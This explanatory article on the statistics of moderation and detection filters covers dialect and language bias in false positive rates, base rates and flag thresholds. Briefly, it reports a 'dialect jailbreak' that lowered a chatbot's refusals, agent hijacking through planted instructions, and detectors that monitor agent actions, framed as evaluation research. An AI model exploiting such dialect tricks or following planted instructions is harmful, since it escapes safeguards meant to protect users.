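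Even with a separate cut-off for minority-style messages, a filter that checked only whether wording was rare would have to flag 20% of the legitimate messages in that group to catch 80% of the attacks. A separate reference model trained on minority-style writing might do better, because it would score the dialect's grammar and vocabulary as ordinary, while gibberish would probably still score as rare. But the operator would need enough text in every style to train such models, and minority styles are by definition scarce in the data.

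Garland favours separate thresholds and would use a detector only for groups and assignments where it passes an audit. Dutta and colleagues also allow a separate classifier for each group, but acknowledge that this explicitly uses a protected attribute such as race or gender.

**Checking more than the wording** can help both groups. Suppose 90% of attacks and 2% of legitimate messages link to a website less than a week old, and that these shares are the same in both styles and don't depend on whether the wording is rare. Using wording and links together raises the total variation distance (TV) between attacks and legitimate messages from 0.79 to 0.95 for the majority style and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the minority style. A filter that flagged the links and ignored the wording would catch 90% of attacks in both groups. Its false positive rate (FPR) would be 2% in both, up from 1% for the majority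 and down from 20% for the minority.

These invented figures favour the extra feature. A real feature might also be more common in minority-style messages, or might mostly repeat what the wording already shows. Attackers can respond by using older websites. The operator also has to collect the information, which may mean looking up every link or keeping records of what people do.

The operator could also ask the sender questions. Schnell notes that a detector reading a finished essay can't choose its evidence, while an interviewer can choose each question based on the previous answers. The goal is to maximize the TV between the two kinds of answers. Choosing questions adaptively can't lower the best achievable TV, because the interviewer can always ignore the answers and follow a fixed list. But if only flagged senders have to answer, most of the extra work falls on legitimate writers who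 were flagged, about half of whom are minority-style writers.

**Raising the majority's false positive rate to 20%** would make the rates equal. The filter could do this by randomly flagging about 19% of the majority-style messages that have ordinary wording. Total false flags would rise from 19,498 to 199,980, and the filter would catch about four more attacks. Minority-style writers would receive exactly as many false flags as before, though their share of the people wrongly flagged would fall to 5%. Dutta and colleagues prove a related result for methods that equalise the rate of missed positives. If one group's positives and negatives are harder to separate, imposing equality on the best classifiers lowers accuracy, as they measure it, for at least one group.

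### Longer texts and repeated messages

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detecting AI-written text becomes less reliable as language models imitate people more closely and the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text shrinks. With a TV of 0.2, for example, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Detecting 90% of AI-written text with a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89. These limits all assume a fixed amount of text.

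Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a person running a detector can often collect more text. For example, someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read many of its posts. The researchers show that if the TV for one sample is above 0 and the samples are independent, the TV for the collection approaches 1 as the collection grows. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1 / TV², so halving the TV for one sample quadruples the number needed.

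The worked case can illustrate this. Suppose every message from an attacker has an 80% chance of containing rare wording and every message from a minority-style writer has a 20% chance, independently of the sender's other messages. The filter now judges senders by several messages at once:

| Messages seen | TV | Example of a rule | Attackers flagged | Minority-style writers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
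| 1 | 0.60 | Rare wording | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.60 | Rare wording in both | 64% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.79 | Rare wording in at least two | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 0.93 | Rare wording in at least five | 85.2% | 0.5% |

With seven messages, the filter catches more attackers than with one and flags only about one minority-style writer in 200. But adding the second message doesn't change the total variation distance (TV). Schnell warns that more text may not improve the best classifier, though it can't make it worse, and that the error is guaranteed to approach zero only under further assumptions.

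The most important assumption here is that each writer's messages are independent. Suppose instead that 80% of attackers and 20% of minority-style writers use rare wording in every message, and the others never do. Later messages then add no information to the first, and the total variation distance (TV) stays at 0.60 however many are read. A dialect or a second-language accent in writing is a lasting habit, so one person's messages are probably neither fully independent nor fully consistent. Reading more messages would help least with the writers whose style most consistently resembles attack text.

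In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't easily ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that stronger dependence raises the number of samples needed. Their extension still assumes that the text contains groups of sentences, such as those on different topics, that are independent of one another. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the TV of longer texts, also assuming that they consist of independent shorter ones.

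Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on human and machine-written passages. A simple classifier had an AUROC of 97% when given two passages from the same kind of source, compared with 73% when given one. They describe the two passages as independent samples, so the gain could be smaller for two texts by the same person.

Waiting for more messages also has drawbacks. A scammer who uses a new account for every victim may send only one message from each, and an attacker who knows the rule could mix in harmless messages with ordinary wording. If the operator lets the first six messages through while waiting for the seventh, some of the harm may happen before it arrives.

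A long record is more useful for clearing regular users. Garland suggests building a profile of each student's writing, so that a new essay can be compared with that student's earlier work instead of an average student's. A messaging service could learn that a certain user always writes in a dialect to which its general model assigns low probability. This would require storing people's messages or a summary of their style, and it would not help newcomers who write in a minority style, because they have no record yet.

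## Measured false positives across dialects and languages

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested how safety filters for image generators handle the same request in different varieties of English. They collected 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in Standard American English and had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite each one in five dialects. One of the filters, NSFW-T, is a small open-source classifier that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. Dividing its detection rate by its false positive rate (FPR) gives the likelihood ratio (LR) of a flag in each variety:

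| Variety | FPR | Detection rate | LR of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 4.6 |
| African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 2.7 |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 1.7 |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 4.4 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 9.1 |

A flag is about five times as strong as evidence against a Jamaican English prompt as against a Chicano English one.

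NSFW-T learned from labelled examples which wording goes with unsafe requests, rather than computing perplexity. But overlap limits each group's FPR for any filter that reads only the text, so we can also ask whether it forces NSFW-T's extra false positives. If another filter catches as many harmful prompts from the same collection with fewer false positives, overlap didn't force the extra ones. Showing that overlap does force a gap is much harder, because it requires proof that no filter could do better.

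The two largest increases in FPR were in African American English and Chicano English. In African American English, the FPR and the detection rate both rose by 16 to 17 percentage points. NSFW-T gave higher scores to both harmless and harmful prompts, so it separated them about as well as before, and a higher cut-off for this dialect might remove much of the gap. In Chicano English, the FPR rose by 28 points but the detection rate rose by only 4.5. The filter was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in this dialect, which a new cut-off probably wouldn't fix.

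### Typos as a control

Dialect might raise the FPR simply because it is unusual. A filter trained mostly on standard English could make more mistakes on any unfamiliar text. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts by replacing, deleting and swapping letters.

They needed the typos to change a prompt as much as the dialect did. They measured the change with CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. For each dialect prompt, a program adjusted the number of typos until the misspelt prompt was about as far from the original as the dialect version was. These are the resulting changes in FPR, in percentage points, for NSFW-T and for LatentGuard, a filter that compares prompts with a set of harmful concepts:

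| Variety | NSFW-T, dialect | NSFW-T, typos | LatentGuard, dialect | LatentGuard, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Singaporean English | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

Typos barely changed the scores from NSFW-T, which counts anything above 0.5 as unsafe. It scored a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard at 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English. Its false positives must therefore come from particular features of the dialects and not from unusual text in general.

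Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the filters as a whole, but it doesn't fit LatentGuard's false positives. Typos raised LatentGuard's false positive rate in every comparison, and in three of the five they raised it more than the dialect did.

The control also matches distance in CLIP rather than rarity. A single misspelling can multiply a sentence's perplexity, so the prompts with typos may have been rarer than the dialect prompts. That would make NSFW-T's tolerance of typos stronger evidence that it reacts to something other than rarity, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure perplexity.

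A more serious limitation is that no native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues had a different model translate them back into standard English, and an automated judge found that 98.5% of the translations had the same content as the originals. An exaggerated imitation of a dialect could pass this check, because it tests meaning and not naturalness. Kim and colleagues don't claim that the prompts represent any speech community, so the FPRs for real speakers could be higher or lower.

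Studies of real speech and writing also find dialect gaps. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested toxicity and sentiment scorers on text from YouTube, Twitter and two collections of spoken interviews. Most of the scorers were biased against expressions from African American English. Machine translation can't explain that result, although the study covers comments and conversation, not image prompts.

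### Filters that miss more harm in dialect

OpenAI's moderation service, the third filter in Kim and colleagues' study, produced almost no false positives. It flagged about five of 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and no more than about six in any dialect. But it caught only 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, and fewer in African American English (26.9%) and Jamaican English (25.4%). Matched typos lowered detection by 1.2 and 2.8 points, so the drop may be partly due to unusual text in general.

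The service also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in Standard German (24.1% against 31.9%), and fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic (25.2% against 27.7%). Its FPR did not change significantly in either case. An audit that counted only false positives would therefore miss that harmful requests get through more often in the regional varieties.

LatentGuard, by contrast, detected more of the harmful prompts in African American English (52.4%) than in standard English (37.3%). Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts, so the higher rate is a problem only if false positives also rise, which they did slightly here.

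NSFW-T treated Indian English almost exactly like standard English, but PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt, did not. By Kim and colleagues' measure, PromptGuard made the image depart from what the user had asked for on 20% of harmless prompts in standard English, 40% in Indian English and 50% in Chicano English. The measure is coarse, since it can also count a change of style or layout.

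*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a "dialect jailbreak" in chatbots. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused far fewer requests when the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, than when the user wrote in standard English and stated a race or nationality.

The differences are smaller in comparison with plain standard English. Of the 1,743 refusals Haq and Saldías counted, 38 were explicit policy refusals and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 requests each, plain standard English had 95 evasions, African American English had 116 and Singlish had 16. African American English therefore didn't reduce evasions. Singlish did, but the study used a single instruction in each dialect, so the difference may come from that particular sentence.

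### Retraining on balanced data

Kim and colleagues also trained new filters with the same design as NSFW-T on their own prompts. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of dialect prompts in it. They kept all versions of a prompt together, in either the training set or the test set, so that no filter could succeed by memorizing a test prompt from its version in another dialect.

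| Training data | Average gap in FPR between dialects and standard English | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% standard English | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 99% standard English | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 points | 99.95% |

Each group is either the harmful or the harmless prompts in one variety. The figures are averages over ten training runs, and results varied widely between runs in the top two rows.

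Adding dialect prompts closed the gap without lowering detection. This took only about 40 prompts across five dialects, or 1% of a training set of roughly 4,150. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts in both the training and test sets. The filters may have learned GPT-5.4's version of each dialect, and 40 examples might not be enough to cover the variety of real speakers.

The near-perfect accuracy also means that harmful and harmless prompts barely overlapped in any dialect. The total variation distance (TV) between them was close to 1, so there was hardly any forced gap. This may be partly because of how Kim and colleagues built the collection. The harmless prompts began as captions of everyday photographs, which GPT-5.4 expanded into lists of keywords and camera settings, while the harmful ones came from a separate benchmark. A classifier could therefore do quite well by recognising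 the format. Real requests are probably harder to separate, and retraining might then leave part of the gap in place.

### When the labels are biased

The finding that filters penalise African American English goes back to *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019). According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used collections of tweets. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The labels were part of the problem, because annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

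In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers from all five sets predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for Standard American English.

Biased labels can make a gap in false positive rates (FPRs) between dialects look unavoidable when it could be removed. If annotators mark harmless tweets in a dialect as offensive, the "offensive" collection will include ordinary speech from that dialect, and offensive text and ordinary dialect speech will seem to overlap more than they do. Biased labels also distort the measured FPR. Suppose annotators wrongly label 20 out of 100 harmless tweets as offensive, and a classifier flags exactly those 20. Its measured FPR is 0% (0 out of 80), but its true FPR is 20% (20 out of 100).

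Researchers often have to guess which tweets are in the dialect, too. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate the probability that a tweet belongs to each of four varieties. If the model assigns tweets to the wrong variety, each group's measured FPR partly reflects other groups' tweets, which can hide some of the difference between groups.

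Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic sentences while giving less weight to features that signal African American English. They report that this substantially reduced the false positive rate for text in the dialect, with little effect on hate speech detection performance. At least some of the gap between dialects in ordinary classifiers could therefore be removed.

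### Hate speech in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured both false positives and missed harm in eleven languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, two collections of short test statements that experts wrote or checked. Their harmless cases were chosen to resemble hate. One example is a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to reject it. Their hateful cases contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The error rates are therefore much higher than they would be for everyday messages.

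The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, and three language models trained to moderate content (PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard). All three models are meant to check requests to chatbots, so hate speech is outside their usual task.

Adding a system's FPR to the share of hateful cases it missed gives a useful total. A system that flagged cases at random would average 100%, and no system can get below 1 − TV. Sabadin and colleagues also report how accurately individual native speakers had labelled the same statements, which gives a comparable total for people:

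| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard, larger version | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 113% | 35% | 61% | 2% |
| Mandarin | 96% | 47% | 67% | 30% |
| French | 95% | 42% | 68% | 60% |
| Arabic | 104% | 92% | 85% | 28% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 100% | 97% | 97% | 16% |

In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless cases and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, so its two error rates add up to about 85 points. Native speakers' error rates add up to 28 points, so similarity between harmless and hateful texts can make at most 28 of those 85 points unavoidable. In Hindi, the limit is 16 of 97 points. Most of these errors are therefore avoidable, at least for a reader who knows the language.

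The comparison has weaknesses. The English test includes only statements that most annotators labeled as intended, which makes the native speakers look better. In French, annotators called 55% of the harmless cases hateful, so the correct answers are disputed. Both language models did about as well as the annotators in French, or better.

The word list's total for English is above 100%, so its LR is below 1. It flagged 52.7% of the harmless cases and 39.3% of the hateful ones, an LR of about 0.75. An offensive word was slight evidence that a statement was harmless, because many of the harmless cases mention explicit insults and the hateful ones contain none.

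**A low FPR can make a system seem fair to people whose language it reads poorly, as the Hindi results show.** The test statements are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online, but the word list has its Hindi entries in the Devanagari script. It flagged no Hindi statements, harmless or hateful. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard flagged fewer harmless statements and missed more hateful ones in Hindi than in any other language.

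A larger model didn't solve the problem. Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the larger one raised the average AUROC across nine of the languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance.

Some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. Even if a filter had an FPR of exactly 10% in ten languages, testing 100 cases in each would produce an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst. Sabadin and colleagues estimated this effect by repeatedly shuffling the results among the languages. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the FPR gap was 11.2 points, and chance alone would give 11.6. For PolyGuard, the figures were 12.3 and 12.6. PolyGuard's FPR was highest in Arabic, but this is weak evidence that it is more likely to flag harmless text in Arabic than in other languages. The gaps in missed hate were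 far larger than chance would explain, at 68.6 points against an expected 23.5 for the larger Qwen3Guard, and 39.3 against 12.7 for PolyGuard.

All three authors disclose ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour. They argue for judging messages by what they do instead of by their vocabulary, but they didn't test a system that works this way, or any Tuteliq product. Their results show a failing of existing filters, but not that the alternative would do better.

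### The same sentence about different groups

False positive rates can also differ between groups because the test contains different sentences for each group. Wang and Song (2026) examined this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, where they ran four language models as hate speech classifiers on HateCheck. The groups in their study are the people a statement is about, who may not be the people writing it.

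One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Wang and Song then looked only at the sentence templates that HateCheck uses for all seven groups, changing only the group's name. On these templates, the false positive rate for statements about Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.8.

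Matching the templates therefore removed a large part of the gap. In the full test, 8 of the model's 13 false positives on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. HateCheck includes sentences with reclaimed slurs for only some groups, so the matched templates exclude them.

Wang and Song conclude that these disparities mostly reflect the make-up of the test. That is a good answer if the question is whether the model treats the same sentence differently when it concerns a different group, but people in different groups don't all write the same sentences. If Black writers use reclaimed slurs more often than others, a filter that flags those slurs will have a higher FPR for Black writers, even if it treats matched templates equally. To estimate that FPR, an operator would need messages in the proportions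 people actually send them.

Using the same templates for each group did not remove the gaps in missed hate. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic lowered Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

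The models correctly classified the same sentences as hateful when they were about other groups, so the text contained enough information to identify them. Overlap between harmful and harmless wording therefore does not make these gaps unavoidable.

### Essays that are too predictable

Minority styles can also be flagged for being too predictable. AI-text detectors often treat low perplexity as suspicious because language models tend to choose probable words. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven such detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.2% for the TOEFL essays and 5.2% for the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

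Even if a detector with these false positive rates caught every AI-written essay, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (1 / 0.612) for the TOEFL writers, compared with about 19 for the eighth-graders.

All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues suspected that limited vocabulary was responsible. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose to 56.7%.

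The groups differed in more than their first language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and their writers answered different questions than the American children did. *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that high detector scores for non-native writers may reflect subject matter, disciplinary conventions or personal habits, and recommends comparing original and edited versions of the same text. Liang and colleagues' editing experiment did something similar, and it suggests that word choice matters a great deal. However, they describe the work as a pilot study with small samples, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

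Later work suggests that the bias depends on the detector and the language. Jiang, a researcher at the testing company ETS, and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, and the researchers found no bias against non-native speakers. Such high accuracy limits how large a bias could be. If a detector misclassified 1% of all essays and non-native speakers wrote a fifth of them, its error rate for those speakers could not exceed 5%. The accuracy might not carry over to essays from newer language models. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) addresses this problem.

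The Czech study by Al Ali and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication in another language. They asked whether Czech detectors are biased against non-native writers and whether a detector can work without relying on perplexity. They report that their answers differ considerably from those of Liang and colleagues, and that the language is a significant factor. They found that texts by non-native writers of Czech tend to have higher perplexity than texts by native writers.

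If someone writes both English and Czech as foreign languages, a detector of AI-written text might therefore flag their English for being too predictable, while a filter for machine-generated attacks might flag their Czech for being too surprising. Neither flag would be much evidence of the writer's intentions. An operator can't tell which group will get more false positives just from knowing that its style is scarce in the training data, and has to test the filter on that group's writing.

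### What would show that a gap is forced

The best evidence that a gap in false positives can be removed comes from testing pairs of filters on the same texts, as Kim and colleagues did in their retraining experiment and Xia and colleagues did with tweets. For Arabic and Hindi, native speakers made far fewer mistakes than the software, which shows that better classification is possible but not that anyone can yet build a filter that achieves it. Comparing Jiang's detectors with those that Liang and colleagues tested provides weaker evidence because the essays were different.

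None of these studies measures the forced minimum, because the performance of a particular filter or reader gives only a lower limit on the TV.

Identical messages sent with different intent could provide the upper limit on TV needed for a proof. Sabadin and colleagues describe an unknown adult who writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old, and an older sibling who sends the same words about a surprise present. No filter that reads only the message can tell these apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this sentence made up 3% of messages from people grooming children and 2% of ordinary family messages in some dialect. No classifier could remove this 2% overlap, so the TV for that dialect could be at most 0.98. If the sentence made up only 0.1% of family messages in another dialect, it would lower that dialect's limit only to 0.999.

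Adding up the overlap from many shared messages would give a lower limit on the forced errors in each group. This would require large samples of both harmful and harmless messages, sorted by the writer's dialect or language. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with even matched pairs of this kind for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

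## Base rates and where to set the threshold for a flag

In the worked case, rare wording has a pooled likelihood ratio (LR) of 41, which would be strong evidence if attacks were common. But only 100 of the 1,000,000 messages are attacks. A filter that stops every message with rare wording catches 80 of them, along with about 19,500 legitimate messages. Its precision is

80 / (80 + 19,498) ≈ 0.41%

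or about one attack in every 245 flagged messages.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 41 gives 41 to 9,999, or about 1 to 244. For a flagged message to be as likely an attack as not, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. With a detection rate of 80%, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.008%, compared with the filter's 1.95%. Even catching every attack would raise the likelihood ratio only to about 51.

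The same filter would be much more useful on a service with more attacks:

| Base rate | Precision with an LR of 41 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.41% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.041% |

When attacks are this rare, precision is roughly the likelihood ratio times the base rate, so an operator who overestimates the base rate tenfold will also overestimate precision about tenfold.

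### Weighing false flags against missed attacks

A filter with low precision can still be useful. An operator may accept many false flags if each one does little harm and a missed attack does great harm.

Let p be the probability that a message is an attack, given its wording. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false flag. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

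p / (1 − p) > cost of a false flag / cost of a miss

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which equal the LR times the prior odds. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives

LR > (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

This rule supplies the cut-off k that the Neyman-Pearson lemma left open.

Suppose a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false flag. In the worked case the threshold is then 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. An operator who knows nothing about a writer's style should flag rare wording, because 41 is above 10. An operator who can recognise the style should flag it in majority-style messages, where the LR is 80, but not in minority-style messages, where it is 4. The totals confirm this, with the cost of one false flag as the unit:

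| Policy | Missed attacks | False flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Flag all rare wording | 20 | 19,498 | 39,498 |
| Flag rare wording only in the majority style | 24 | 9,499 | 33,499 |

Exempting the minority style lowers the total cost by about 6,000, so even an operator who cared only about the total, and not how it fell on different groups, would do it.

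The conclusion depends on the base rate. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, the threshold would be about 1, and rare wording would justify a flag in either style. If only one message in 100,000 were an attack, the threshold would rise to about 100, and rare wording would no longer be enough to justify a flag in either style.

A very low base rate can also offset the great harm of a miss. If a miss did 10 million times as much harm as a false flag, but only one message in 100 million were an attack, the threshold would again be about 10. AI developers face a similar problem with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the trade-off behind the company's biology filters on the grounds that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". When a filter flags a request, the software sends it to Opus 5, a capable model with less ability in biology, so a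 legitimate biologist gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. The great harm of a miss and the fairly small harm of a false flag are both reasons for a low threshold, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the base rate.

### Warnings, reviews, blocks and bans

An operator can respond to a flag in several ways, which differ in how much they burden legitimate senders and how much harm they prevent. For each response, the "cost of a miss" in the rule is the harm that response would have prevented.

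The figures below are invented. They assume that a successful attack costs its victim $1,000, that warning the recipient prevents a fifth of attacks from succeeding, that a human reviewer recognises 90% of attacks, and that a ban prevents four later attacks from the same account. The base rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Response | Cost if the message is legitimate | Harm prevented if it is an attack | LR needed |
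|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $0.05 | $200 | 2.5 |
| Human review | $1 | $900 | 11 |
| Block | $5 | $1,000 | 50 |
| Account ban | $1,000 | $5,000 | 2,000 |

Rare wording in a minority-style message has a likelihood ratio of 4, which justifies only a warning. In a majority-style message, it exceeds the thresholds for a warning, a review and a block. In both cases it falls far short of the threshold for a ban.

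When the probability of an attack exceeds the threshold for a response, that only shows the response is better than doing nothing. A flagged majority-style message has about a 0.8% chance of being an attack. Reviewing it prevents about $7 of expected harm and costs about $1, while blocking it prevents about $8 and costs about $5, so the operator should choose the review.

The threshold for a ban corresponds to a precision of one in six, which means operators ban five innocent people for each attacker. Operators who find that unacceptable must think a wrongful ban costs more than $1,000.

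OpenAI grades its responses in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company may reroute requests that look like risky cybersecurity work to a fallback model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI warns developers that it may temporarily revoke access to a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, if suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds. If a customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. A false flag then does far more harm, because everyone in the organisation loses access, so the evidence should be correspondingly stronger.

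An operator can also wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait when hackers are a tiny share of users. In simulations, a simple version of this policy performed better than several common rules, including acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting is more attractive when an attack takes time to do damage.

### Alarms that people stop believing

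Computer security researchers encountered the base-rate problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) examined software that searches logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. The site has one or two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records.

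Taking two intrusions a day and grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which 2 are intrusions. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000, and Bayes' rule gives

precision = (0.00002 × detection rate) / (0.00002 × detection rate + 0.99998 × FPR)

Three of his results show how much depends on the FPR:

| Detection rate | FPR | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 67% |
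| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 2% |

Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has little effect on precision, but raising the false positive rate a hundredfold reduces it to nearly zero. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. At a 70% detection rate, that gives a likelihood ratio of 70,000.

Axelsson's site has one security officer, who probably has other duties. He required at least half of the alarms to be real because he assumed the officer would otherwise learn to ignore them, even if there were few enough to investigate. His expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), supports this with research on people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took this research to mean that most operators would have lost all faith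 in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

Axelsson's standard is much stricter than the cost rule, which can justify reviewing messages when fewer than 1% of them are attacks. Including the reviewer's attention in the calculation can reconcile the two. In the worked case, a reviewer of flagged majority-style messages would see one attack in every 126 messages. If boredom reduced the share of attacks the reviewer recognised from 90% to 10%, each review of an attack would prevent only $100 of harm on average. The LR needed for a review would then rise from 11 to 100, and rare wording would no longer justify a review. Attackers can exploit this fatigue. Axelsson mentions old security lore that the best time to defeat an ordinary alarm is during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

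His base rate was a guess, and he called his probabilities subjective. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the same precision, so 1 in 100,000 is not a general standard for filters. The same method works for any service whose base rate is known.

In the 2000 article, Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. The anomaly detectors treated unusual activity as suspicious, much as a perplexity filter treats unusual wording as suspicious. Their FPRs were at least ten times too high. Some other detectors came close, including the best of those that look for known attack patterns. He doubted that these results would carry over to real networks, partly because one of the main tests used simulated traffic that may not have varied enough to cause false alarms.

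### Detectors for hijacked AI agents

Researchers still often test detectors on far more attacks than real services are likely to see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) covers detectors for AI agents, which use tools such as email and payment services on a user's behalf. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The detectors check a record of the agent's actions afterwards for signs of hijacking.

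Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. They expect the real share to be small but don't know what it is, so they calculated precision at several base rates.

One of their detectors, a fairly simple statistical model, had an AUROC of 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. At the chosen cut-off it caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of harmless ones, for an LR of about 4. The same two rates imply very different precision depending on the share of hijacked sessions:

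| Hijacked share of sessions | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

At 2%, an analyst would open about twelve false alerts for every true one.

Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the harmless sessions that the benchmark includes as difficult cases. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. Even an operator who knew the base rate exactly could therefore be wrong about precision by a factor of three.

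AlignmentCheck, a more sophisticated detector released by Meta, had a similar problem. It asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision at a 2% base rate was 32% on one benchmark and 5.4% on another. The second benchmark is synthetic, and neither figure is a reliable forecast for a particular company's agents.

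### What AI developers publish

To use any of these formulas, an operator needs a base rate. The figures that AI developers publish give only indirect information about it.

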